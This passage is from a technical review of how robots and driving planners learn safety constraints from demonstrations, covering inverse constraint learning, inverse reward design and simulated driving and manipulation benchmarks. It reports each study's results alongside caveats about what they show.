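In the warehouse, the person turns off the straight line to go around the stairwell. A small change in steering at that point keeps the robot on the straight line. This path scores higher than the person's in the learned model, so the learner treats the stretch the person avoided as unsafe without the robot ever driving it.

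Like the earlier proofs, this inference requires an optimal expert, and it also requires the model and $\hat V$ to be exact. Real learners don't meet these conditions exactly, so Zhang and colleagues checked the alternatives against the hidden rules. In five tasks, between 92 and 100 per cent of the alternatives the learner kept broke the rule at some point.

The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe an optimum under constraints. At such an optimum, if a small change would raise the reward, a constraint must be blocking it. The learner adjusts its constraint to fit these conditions along the demonstrations while keeping the demonstrated states permitted.

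Neither half of the method worked well alone. A constraint trained only on the invented alternatives rejected every step in a large set of test recordings. One trained only on the KKT conditions was too permissive in four of the five tasks. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, it accepted 99 per cent of the recorded steps, while the true rule permitted 77 per cent. The full method accepted 68 per cent of those steps and was somewhat too strict in all five tasks.

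### Counterfactual KKT against ICSDICE

The five tasks used simulated legged robots. Each task had 50 demonstrations, totalling about 50,000 recorded steps. Counterfactual KKT learned its constraint from these demonstrations alone, while ICSDICE also received 200,000 steps from other policies. The table gives the number of steps, in a test of 1,000, on which the resulting policy broke the hidden rule, averaged over ten training runs.

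| Robot and hidden limit | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Four-legged robot, joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| One-legged hopper, foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah (a two-legged runner), position | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Two-legged walker, forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 |

Counterfactual KKT lowered the average in every task, by 35 to 97 per cent, although breaking a speed limit on 74 steps in 1,000 is still poor. The results also don't show that safe recordings are enough to train a safe policy, because both methods trained their final policies partly on the 200,000 extra steps, after discarding those that violated the learned constraint.

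The number of violations is a poor measure of how accurate the learned constraint is. For the half-cheetah, the learned danger score ranked an unsafe state above a safe one 99 per cent of the time, but the policy still broke the rule on 54 steps. For the hopper, the score ranked them correctly only 60 per cent of the time, close to chance, yet the policy broke the rule on 18 steps.

Four mazes give a cleaner comparison, because an ordinary route-finding program planned directly on the learned map. The learner had about 30,000 steps of safe demonstrations per maze. The simulated vehicle spent between 4 and 9 per cent of its time in forbidden areas with Counterfactual KKT's maps, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE's. Even with the true map, it spent between 0 and 6 per cent of its time there, because the controller sometimes clipped corners.

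If the learner knows the form of the constraint, it needs much less data. A related method by Zhang and colleagues, given a single demonstration and the fact that the constraint was a minimum position, estimated a limit of −2.98 for the half-cheetah, whose true limit was −3. For a four-legged robot with the same true limit, it estimated −2.05, which would stop the robot almost one unit early. ICSDICE estimated −3.99 for that robot, which would let it go almost one unit too far.

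The method also depends on a good description of the reward. When a neural network's approximation replaced the true reward, the half-cheetah's violations rose from 54 to 134. They fell to 51 when the approximation also had to match how the true reward changes with small changes in state and action, but supplying that information requires already knowing the reward.

All these tests kept the hazards that had shaped the demonstrations. In the warehouse, none of the invented trips would go over the loading edge, because each must score higher than the expert's trip.

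### One task or ten

Kim and colleagues tested their constraint-learning game on a single task and on ten tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze. It could pass through the walls, but incurred a one-point penalty for each step inside them. The learner received demonstrations of ten tasks with different destinations, along with the reward for each, but had no access to the real maze. A deep network represented the constraint.

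After one round of the game, the learned policies matched the expert's reward and constraint violations across the ten tasks. In later rounds, the network recovered the approximate layout of the walls. When it learned from one task, it added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the destinations. Training ten separate networks and combining their answers didn't solve the problem. The tests used the same maze and ten tasks as the training, so they don't measure performance with a new destination or a new kind of hazard.

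In two simpler experiments, a four-legged robot had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a line. The learner had 20 demonstrations, the reward and a simulator, and was told that the rule was a linear limit on speed or position. It recovered both limits almost exactly, and both policies earned more reward than the expert. The policy for the position limit also had a lower violation cost than the expert, but the violation cost of the policy for the speed limit was 21.6 higher than the expert's, so a nearly exact constraint didn't guarantee the expert's level of safety.

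Kim and colleagues compared these results with a version of Chou and colleagues' 2018 method. This version inferred much less accurate constraints, and its violation cost exceeded the expert's by 1,958 for the position limit and 135 for the speed limit. But episodes of 1,000 steps or more were too long for the original method's trajectory sampling, so Kim and colleagues replaced it with a search over policies. They also relaxed the original yes-or-no conditions into a regression problem. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well the original method works on the small problems it suits.

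Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the expert's actions. The learner no longer recovered the exact limits, but, as their theorem predicts, its policies earned more reward than the noisy expert and were about as safe.

### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what has happened so far. A warehouse robot might have to stay out of a loading zone until it has passed a checkpoint. A map of forbidden positions can't express this rule, because the same position is forbidden before the checkpoint and permitted after it. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learned such rules as formulas in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

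Their method keeps the structure of Kim's game but changes how the opponent chooses constraints. A genetic algorithm starts with a population of simple formulas, then swaps and alters their parts. It favours short formulas that every demonstration satisfies and the planner's earlier trips violate. The planner then learns a policy that maximises the known reward under the best formula.

In one navigation task, the robot always had to avoid red regions, and it had to avoid blue regions until it reached a green one. The learner had 20 demonstrations, and the state included the distance to the nearest region of each colour. It recovered the rule with slightly different distances, such as 0.205 instead of 0.2 for red. The tests used workspaces 1.5 times as large, with regions of different number, size and position. Two other tasks used 100 demonstrations each. In one, a roller had to press on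 the ground between two points. In the other, a gripper had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it. Training used holes tilted by up to 10 degrees, and testing used holes tilted by 45 and 90 degrees.

In these new environments, the comparison methods, which included Kim's game, broke the rule on more than 85 per cent of trips in almost every case. The exception, a method that learned a layered policy for the roller, often got stuck at the start. Cho and colleagues' policies had the lowest violation rates but still broke the rule on 63 per cent of peg insertions. A single bad step counted as a violation, and most of these violations were slight.

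They then examined example formulas separately from the policies, using only trips that obeyed the learned formula. These trips broke the true rule 11 per cent of the time for the peg and 8 per cent on average across four tasks. The learned formula therefore seems to have matched the true rule much better than the policy followed the formula. Cho and colleagues attribute part of the gap to their policy training, which penalises violations but lets enough reward outweigh the penalty.

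The experiments varied the layout and difficulty but kept the kinds of hazard the same. The rule about red regions carried over because red meant the same thing in every workspace. No formula would have included a forbidden purple region. Cho and colleagues also used the learned rule on a real robot arm, which inserted pegs into holes at three new angles. For each angle, they trained a policy for four hours, with up to 10,000 steps on the real equipment.

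### A different car, and a learned filter

Qadri and colleagues tested their claim about backward reachable tubes with two simulated cars and a circular obstacle. They used demonstrations from about 200 combinations of start and destination. They gave the learner the rewards and a simulator for training policies, but not the obstacle's location. A neural network represented the constraint as a function of position and heading.

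Both cars moved forward at 0.6 by default, and a disturbance could push them at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could change its speed by 1.5, so it could reverse at 0.9, faster than the push. The clumsy car could change its speed by only 0.7, so it could reverse at 0.1 at most. A push could carry it into the obstacle even while it was backing away.

A numerical solver, which unlike the learner was given the obstacle, computed the backward reachable tube for each car. The tube was much larger for the clumsy car, and the learned constraints differed in the same way. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They limited the number of tasks because each one required training a policy from scratch. They argue that a constraint learned from one car can make the other too cautious, but they didn't test this by driving either car under the other's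 constraint, and they kept the obstacle the same throughout.

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, turned an inferred constraint into a safety filter. A control barrier function $B$ is positive in the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. The filter takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes and finds the closest action that satisfies

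$$\dot B + \alpha B \ge 0$$

where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. For a robot that can change its speed instantly, $B$ could be the distance to the stairs. With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 4 metres away, and at half a metre per second from 1 metre away, so it never arrives.

The learner has a model of how the machine moves and a reference controller that ignores safety. It runs this controller with the current filter and trains a classifier to distinguish the resulting states from the expert's. It then uses the classifier to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, and trains $B$ on the labels. The tests covered a point robot and a car avoiding a circular obstacle, an inverted pendulum, and a quadrotor avoiding the ground.

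Yang and Sibai report that their method outperformed two methods that treat states outside the demonstrations as unsafe, and performed about as well as a filter trained with the true labels. Their experts made the constraint easier to infer, because they used the same reference controller with a correct filter and so departed from it only for safety. The tests also involved the same hazards as the demonstrations. A neural barrier function lacks the guarantee that comes with a correctly constructed one.

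### Planning with every constraint that fits

The methods described so far choose a single constraint, although the recordings usually fit many. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) kept every constraint that fit and planned with a belief, which assigns each one a probability. Engineers specify the constraint's general form, such as a box, and the learner works out which dimensions are consistent with an expert who was at least locally optimal.

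Suppose the recordings show that a stairwell extends between 2 and 6 metres from a wall, with every length in that range equally likely. A route 6 metres from the wall is safe, while a route 5 metres from it has a one in four chance of being unsafe, because the stairwell may be longer than 5 metres. A planner that assumes the shortest stairwell consistent with the recordings would classify both routes as safe. A planner that uses the full probability distribution can take the outer route, or accept a specified risk for a shorter trip.

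The robot also updates its belief as it moves. If a sensor detects solid floor 5 metres from the wall, the planner removes the longer stairwells from the set and plans again. Chou and colleagues proved probabilistic safety guarantees for the plans and tested the method on a seven-joint arm and a quadrotor. They report that it was safer and more efficient than the methods they compared it with.

The learner in these tests already knew the form of the constraints and was uncertain about their details, so the tests didn't include a new type of hazard. In the warehouse, the belief can include the loading edge only if the engineers allow for a second hazard, and the edge's probability would come almost entirely from their initial assumptions.

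### Lava

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) asked in *Inverse Reward Design* what a robot should do about a hazard that its designer forgot. In their example, the designer writes a reward for a robot that travels over dirt and grass to reach a target, but the robot is later used in a place with lava. The written reward has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that optimizes it literally may drive straight through.

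They proposed treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the places the designer had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, one for each type of terrain, and $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer really wants. The designer is likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour in the original environment:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

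Here $\xi$ is a trajectory that the robot would follow in that environment under the written weights, $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each terrain it crosses, and $\beta$ describes how reliably the designer chooses well. If the original environment has no lava, the amount of lava in $\phi(\xi)$ is always zero, so the true weight on lava has no effect on the formula. The robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before it saw the written reward.

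The robot samples many sets of weights from this belief and picks the trajectory with the highest worst-case score. Suppose each metre of concrete scores −1, and the score per metre of a surface the robot has never seen is equally likely to be −10, −1 or +5. The short route crosses 20 metres of concrete and 3 metres of the new surface. The long route crosses 40 metres of concrete, so it scores −40. The new surface averages −2 per metre, so the short route scores −26 on average, and a planner that maximises the average score takes it. But the short route's worst score is −50, so a risk-averse planner takes the long route.

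In grid-world simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot planning this way was less likely to enter the lava than one planning with the written reward. The experiment tested a type of hazard absent from the original environment, but the robot learned from a written reward instead of demonstrations.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to demonstrations. Its method models the reward as a weighted sum of terrain features and infers a probability distribution over the weights from a small set of human demonstrations. If the demonstrations provide little or no information about a terrain, its weight remains uncertain, and the planner uses a pessimistic weight for it when building the cost map.

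They tested this in a three-dimensional simulation with terrain absent from the demonstrations. The robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three scenarios. In all three, it accumulated less risk than the methods they compared it with, and it needed no extra demonstrations.

A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain will also go round a harmless rubber mat. A long enough detour can also outweigh the penalty for crossing unfamiliar terrain. If the long route in the example were 60 metres, the planner would send the robot across the unknown surface. The penalty also applies only if the robot recognises that the surface is new. If its vision system labels the space beyond the loading edge as dark concrete, the planner uses the known cost of concrete and sends the robot across.

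## Experiments with driving planners in simulation

Driving researchers have far more demonstrations than were used in the robot experiments above, but almost none of their recordings contain a crash. Driving is therefore a good test of whether having more data makes up for missing the situations that careful drivers never demonstrate.

### Shifted images and invented crashes

ALVINN's training data lacked examples of recovering from mistakes, so Dean Pomerleau, who built the system, created them by altering the camera images. His software shifted and rotated each image so that the vehicle seemed to be off-centre or at an angle to the road. It then paired the altered image with the steering that would bring the vehicle back, so nobody had to swerve towards the verge to produce the example.

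Decades later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale did something similar at Waymo, a self-driving car company, and described it in *ChauffeurNet* (2019). Their network planned from a top-down drawing of the road and the traffic. Cloning wasn't good enough even with 30 million recorded examples, so they altered some of the recorded paths. They pushed the car sideways and turned it at the midpoint of a stretch, then drew a smooth path through that point with the original start and end, so that the second half showed the car recovering.

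Some bent paths left the road or went through another car, so Bansal and colleagues added training penalties for leaving the road and for overlapping with an object. The engineers supplied this information, which was not in the recordings, when they defined what counts as a collision.

### The brake light

Training on made-up examples of recovery doesn't help a planner that has learned to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes after seeing a pedestrian, and the light comes on a moment later. The camera films both the road and the dashboard.

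Suppose the camera takes ten frames a second, and in a 30-second recording the driver brakes once, for three seconds. The rule "brake if the brake light is on" is right on 298 of the 300 frames. It fails only on the frame where braking starts, when the light is still off, and on the frame just after braking ends, when the light is still on. Learning to find pedestrians in an image is much harder and would correct at most those two frames. But when the planner drives, the light comes on only after the planner has braked, so a planner that follows this rule never brakes.

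Taping over the light helps, but more recordings of the same kind don't, as with the yellow sign in the warehouse. A planner can therefore drive better with less information. De Haan and colleagues confirmed this on Atari games, where clones played worse when the screen displayed the player's previous action. To fix the problem, they trained a policy that can work from any subset of its inputs, then used trial runs or questions to the expert to find which subset to rely on.

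A car's recent motion can mislead a planner in the same way, so *ChauffeurNet* hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples.

### Adding a penalty for collisions

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns by trial and error from a reward. They used 6.4 million ten-second segments for training and 10,000 for testing, all taken from over 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's fleet in San Francisco.

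To grade segments by danger, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether an existing planner would have a collision or near miss when driving a segment in simulation. They trained it on 5,600 dangerous and 80,000 harmless examples that people had labelled, then used it to rank 4 million more segments. They took the 1, 10 and 50 per cent ranked most dangerous as separate training and test sets.

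The reward covered only collisions and leaving the road:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}}-1,\,0) + \max\bigl(\min(d_{\text{edge}}-1,\,0),\,-2\bigr)$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is how far the car is inside the road edge, which is negative once it has left the road. Passing 40 centimetres from another vehicle reduces the reward by 0.6 points, and there is no penalty for staying at least a metre from everything. Training maximised the total reward plus a weighted term for matching the human's actions. The imitation term had more influence on the driving where recordings were plentiful, and the reward had more influence in unfamiliar states.

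The table gives the share of segments on which each planner collided or left the road at least once, averaged over three training runs. All four planners trained on the hardest 10 per cent of segments, which gave each method its best results. "Closed-loop imitation" is MGAIL, in which the planner drives in the simulator and learns to produce trajectories like the human's.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, whole test set | Distance covered, relative to the human |
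|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than closed-loop imitation, the reduction Lu and colleagues advertise, and 55 per cent less often than plain cloning. On the whole test set, however, it did no better than closed-loop imitation. It also covered less distance, so part of its safety may have come from driving more slowly.

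The reward also changed the kinds of failure. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures from each planner by type. The imitation planner clipped something in 16 cases and the combined planner in 8, while they left the road in 8 and 2 cases respectively. But another road user ran into the car in 15 of the combined planner's failures and only 6 of the imitation planner's. The simulator replayed other road users' recorded movements, so they couldn't brake if the planner's car wasn't where the human driver's had been. The experiment can't show how many of those 15 collisions real drivers would have prevented.

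### Choosing what to record

In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) tried to improve the recordings instead of adding a reward. CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with video-game graphics, and its built-in autopilot served as the expert. The autopilot picks a direction at random at junctions, so ordinary recording leaves the mix of turns to chance. Kieto wrote a program that lists every starting point on the map, works out which turns are possible from each one, and keeps a 30-second recording only if the autopilot made a turn that the dataset was still short of. This produced 448 recordings, or about 3.3 hours, from two towns.

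Kieto reports that an early version, trained on about seven minutes of manual driving, collided in roughly one run in ten. The final planner drove for hours without a collision on the training routes and on new ones, and managed a town with differently shaped roads. It sometimes left the road and returned, although no training recording started more than 25 centimetres from the lane centre or 3 degrees off the lane's heading.

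These results are encouraging but weak. Kieto acknowledges logging neither the number of closed-loop runs nor the distance driven. The amount of data grew along with its coverage, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The planner drove with no other traffic and received lane positions computed from the car's true location. The training images also showed guide points that the simulator had drawn on the road, so the planner may have learned to follow those points.

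Coverage was also hard to balance. Even with recordings selected by turn, 89 per cent of the training examples showed the car going straight, because turning lasts only a few seconds in each recording. The prediction error on right turns stayed about twice as high as on straight stretches. Kieto proposes training on 7 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 3.3 hours of the same kind of recording to isolate the effect of quantity.

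### Longer imitation and at-fault failures

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, used a more realistic simulator, Nvidia's AlpaSim, which rebuilds streets in 3D from real recordings and renders what the cameras would see wherever the planner drives. They started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car in front but can't turn at junctions. The test had 433 scenes, with one run in each. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed four metres from its route.

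The original openpilot scored zero in 247 scenes. Training on human recordings cut the number of zero-scoring scenes to 91. Five rounds of a DAgger-style procedure, in which a program took the states the planner reached and labelled each with a path back to the lane, cut it to 35. When Gao and colleagues left those labelled states out of the final training, most of the gain from the five rounds disappeared. Leaving out examples with an artificially shifted or rotated viewpoint, a technique Pomerleau had used earlier, also lowered the score.

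Extra imitation of human drivers, by contrast, gave no clear benefit and sometimes hurt performance. Directly copying the human recordings of the training scenes reduced the average score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing one block of additional imitation examples raised it by 0.033. Four other variants that relied more on human recordings each added between 3 and 18 at-fault failures. One of these, which continued the imitation for longer, had the lowest open-loop error in its group but added the most at-fault failures. This evidence is only suggestive, because the change in that variant's overall score was within the noise and most of these variants were trained only once.

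A plausible reason for the harm is that a recording shows the right action for the time and place where the human was. Suppose a human reaches a junction just after a crossing car has cleared it, and accelerates. A planner that arrives two seconds earlier and copies the acceleration hits the crossing car. In 31 of the 35 front collisions for which Gao and colleagues knew the human's timing, the final planner was ahead of the human, by a median of two seconds. They caution that their rules for keeping up speed may have contributed.

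None of the training taught the planner to brake. The planner caused front collisions in about 15 scenes both before and after the five rounds. When Gao and colleagues switched off a hand-written rule that limits speed behind another vehicle, along with two minor rules, the number rose to 76.

### Ordinary turns

The same research group then asked why planners with near-human benchmark scores fail at junctions. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 269 turns from AlpaSim and two similar simulators, Odyssey and HUGSIM, and tested six published planners and their own version of openpilot. A planner failed a turn if it caused a collision, left the road, stalled, missed the turn or never reached the junction. Running a red light didn't count as a failure. On HUGSIM, each planner drove every turn from eight slightly different starts.

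The NAVSIM column gives the planner's score on that benchmark, out of 100. The other columns give the percentage of turns passed.

| Planner | NAVSIM, version 2 | AlpaSim, 57 turns | Odyssey, 113 turns | HUGSIM, 99 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13 | 38 | 54 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 | 28 | 42 |
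| garage | 88.6 | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Retrained openpilot | 88.7 | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

Under a stricter rule, the plans of AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of the turns within NAVSIM itself. The strong correlation Wang and colleagues found between NAVSIM and closed-loop scores may still hold across planners of very different quality, but among planners within three points of each other, the NAVSIM score doesn't predict which ones can turn.

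In failed turns, the car usually ran off the road or hit something beside it. About nine in ten of these failures involved no collision with another vehicle. On HUGSIM, the same planner often passed a turn from one starting point and failed it from another, even though the two drives looked alike until the car entered the junction.

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues changed the car's position or heading at the junction entrance, on turns that three of the planners normally passed. Shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. Rotating it by 4 degrees, in the direction each planner was sensitive to, made the planners fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns. On turns that normally failed, rotating each plan to correct the car's heading error, typically a degree or two, rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotating it by the same amount in a random direction rescued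 3. The planners could plan the turn from the human's position but did not correct their own small errors enough.

Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained their planner on demonstrations of the recovery. The planner then completed 23 of 27 turns with such a push, while a copy trained for equally long without the new data completed 14. On turns without a push, the planner was no better than the copy in any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was about 17 percentage points lower.

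The extra training made the planner rely on the route line from its map, much as a cloned policy can rely on a brake light. Odyssey's route line can be metres away from the correct lane at corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the planner had driven cleanly before the extra training, it managed 2 afterwards with the supplied route and 11 with an accurate one.

### Tests built around rare events

Emergencies are not well represented in human driving, so several benchmarks create them. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) puts a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in the planner's way on a rebuilt street, in the style of European consumer crash tests. Gao and colleagues cite collision rates on this benchmark of 89 per cent for UniAD and 93 per cent for the planner VAD. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) measured 66.7 per cent for UniAD over 2,000 runs on the same benchmark. The difference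 shows that collision rates from different papers aren't directly comparable, though both UniAD rates are very high.

NavSafe-∞, a 2026 benchmark based on real driving logs, has 280 scenarios in 28 categories. Gao and colleagues report that the best of 20 learned planners succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 81 per cent for a planner built from hand-written rules. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports a success rate of 29.4 per cent for one imitation planner. Choosing more carefully among its candidate paths raised this to 31.1 per cent. With a different planner in AlpaSim, the same approach increased progress and reduced off-road driving but slightly increased collisions. That test used 100 scenes, with three runs for each setting.

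In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to control people and vehicles in more than 230 unusual scenes, with three variations of each. They report a safety score between 0 and 1 instead of a collision rate. The rule-based planner PDM Closed scored 0.77, and a hybrid of rules and learning scored about the same. Five planners that rely on learning scored between 0.30 and 0.66. A simpler rule-based planner scored 0.51, so rules weren't enough by themselves. The planner that made the most progress had a safety score of 0.43.

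Some tests of rare situations are still close to open-loop tests. *Centaur* (2025) introduced navsafe (unrelated to NavSafe-∞), a set of unusual moments selected from NAVSIM using the US road-safety agency's categories of pre-crash situations. The set keeps NAVSIM's format, so a planner never has to continue driving after its own mistake.

### The case for more and better-chosen demonstrations

Perhaps these planners have not been trained on enough data. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) gives the best evidence for this view. It compares models of different sizes from one family and finds that closed-loop failures fall as a power law of pretraining compute. Open-loop performance also improved. The paper notes that earlier studies that found a mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop performance had compared different kinds of model. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) cites a study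 by Naumann and colleagues in which multiplying the training data by a given factor brought a roughly constant improvement in both kinds of test.

This doesn't contradict the openpilot result, since training for longer on the same recordings is different from training a larger model on more of them. But failures can fall slowly under a power law. If ten times as much computing cut failures by 20 per cent, halving them would take about 1,300 times as much. The curve is also an average over the test scenes, so it can fall steadily while the planner learns nothing about a hazard missing from those scenes.

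Training on a well-chosen subset of demonstrations can work better than training on all of them. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, clones trained on all 6.4 million segments failed on 9.7 per cent of the hardest test segments, while those trained on only the 400,000 that the classifier ranked as hardest failed on 5.8 per cent. Narrowing the selection to the hardest 40,000 raised the failure rate to 7.7 per cent. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier study in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. However, Waymo's selection depended on thousands of human judgements about danger, so the improvement didn't come from the demonstrations alone.

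Researchers can also generate rare events that are missing from the recordings. Theocharous and colleagues took reconstructions of ordinary streets and steered one of the recorded vehicles onto a collision course with the car. A program then computed a swerve or a stop that would avoid the crash, and they used this maneuver as the demonstration. They trained two planners on 100 of these scenarios mixed with 100 ordinary scenes, then ran each planner 2,000 times on NeuroNCAP.

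SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent after training on the demonstrations. SparseDrive chooses among a fixed set of typical paths, and Theocharous and colleagues had added evasive ones to the set. Adding them without the training raised the rate to 57.0 per cent, so the improvement came from the demonstrations. UniAD's collision rate barely changed, from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent, although its open-loop error three seconds ahead, on new generated scenes, fell from 16.8 to 2.0 metres. SparseDrive's open-loop error on those scenes rose. The SparseDrive result may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Theocharous and colleagues reported the version from the point in training where closed-loop performance peaked.

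*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with real videos of rare events. Many such videos come from a single dashboard camera, but planners need several views, so a video-generating model filled in the missing ones. In AlpaSim tests with complicated junctions, cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, the collision rate of a planner called Alpamayo R1 fell from 58.8 per cent to zero after training that included the generated views.

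Most of that improvement seems to have come from 10,000 randomly chosen clips rather than from the rare events. Training on those clips alone apparently brought the rate down to 11.1 per cent. The sample may also be very small. OpenLongTail describes 53 events with two runs each, but its percentages fit fractions with a denominator of 17 or 18. In that case the rare-event data prevented two collisions, and zero collisions in 18 independent events is compatible with a true rate of up to 15 per cent. Adding generated views from a second source of videos brought the rate back up to 5.6 per cent, or one event in 18.

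*DriveZero* (2026) reports that, after training on additional simulated data, its camera-based planner scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, above the human driver's 94.8. This open-loop score is notable, but it doesn't show that the planner can turn. Gao and colleagues couldn't include the planner in their turn tests because its developers hadn't released working code. The planner also learned from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't come from imitation alone.

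Well-chosen demonstrations can therefore greatly reduce failures, especially if they begin in states the planner reaches or show how to escape a particular danger. But in each case, somebody had to know which danger to look for. The three types of training scenario in *CriticalScenes* cover only threats from other vehicles, so they don't teach a planner to avoid other hazards, such as a missing manhole cover.

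### Replayed traffic and rebuilt streets

Simulated traffic can make a planner look either worse or better than it is. In the openpilot study, Gao and colleagues had their planner stop exactly where the human had stopped and wait as long as the human had. This produced no measurable gain, partly because a planner that set off a little late was hit from behind by a replayed car, where a real driver would usually have waited. Real drivers also react in ways that no replay includes, such as hesitating because the planner has crept forward.

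Reactive traffic also has problems. In Gu and colleagues' simulator, the pedestrians controlled by language models moved at 2.0 metres per second, compared with 1.0 in the recordings. They carried out the intended behaviour in 89 per cent of checked cases. To save computing time in the collision tests, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' movements in advance and replayed them for every planner, so these pedestrians couldn't react to the car either.

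A planner can also score well because the simulated street is too empty. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested planners without cameras. One scored 32.2 per cent on a set of HUGSIM scenes, close to the 36.4 per cent of a comparable planner with cameras. The paper attributes the small gap to scenes with little interaction. In another simulator, the gap between planners with and without cameras grew substantially once they drove in closed loop.

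Rebuilt streets look most realistic near the path of the car that recorded them. The further a planner strays from that path, the more the simulator has to fill in, and blurred or missing objects can cause mistakes that wouldn't happen on a real road. Four planners that had never trained in AlpaSim failed at least half of its 433 scenes, and Gao and colleagues warn that these failures reflect unfamiliar images as well as poor driving. In the turn tests, planners passed 64 per cent of turns on average in the simulator their developers had used and 36 per cent in the other two. On Odyssey, replacing the software that turns a planned path into steering also halved the number of turns that the retrained openpilot passed.

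A collision rate from such a test doesn't measure how often a planner would crash per mile on the road, because the designers choose how often a car swerves into the planner's path and which physical effects to simulate. Waymo's experiment modelled the car as a two-wheeled vehicle whose tyres never slip, so the simulated car couldn't skid on ice.

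## Experiments with robot manipulation policies

A driving planner can treat almost any contact as a failure, but a robot arm has to touch things to do its job. Demonstrations of manipulation are therefore full of contact, and the recordings have no labels showing which contacts did harm. Most recent experiments use vision-language-action models, and nearly all take place in simulation.

### Training on demonstrations, and the LIBERO benchmark

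Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, a network that has learned to relate pictures to text. They attach a component that outputs actions and train it by behaviour cloning on demonstrations, which pair the camera images and the instruction with the movements the operator commanded.

Some models predict rounded actions one after another. Others, including the widely used π0 and π0.5, generate a short sequence of continuous actions by a method called flow matching. Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, describe the steps for a small policy of their own. Training mixes a recorded action sequence $a$ with random noise $x_0$:

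$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau a$$

where $\tau$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture along with information about the scene and the instruction. It learns to predict $a - x_0$, the direction from the noise to the operator's actions, and pays a penalty equal to the squared error. To act, it starts from fresh noise and takes ten small steps in the directions it predicts, which gives a chunk of 20 actions. The robot executes ten of them before observing again. The penalty depends only on the distance from the operator's actions, so it doesn't measure how hard the arm presses or what it knocks over.

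The standard test for these models is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Most evaluations use four groups of ten tasks, which emphasise spatial relations, different objects, different goals and longer sequences. A typical instruction is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket. The simulator records a success if the goal condition is met within a time limit, regardless of how the arm moved. Recent models typically succeed in well over 90 per cent of trials.

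### Moving the objects, the camera and the arm

In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called ABot-M0 on LIBERO, where it succeeded in 96.75 per cent of 2,000 trials. They then ran it, without further training, on LIBERO-Plus, a set of 10,030 variations of the LIBERO tasks, and its success rate fell to 80.03 per cent.

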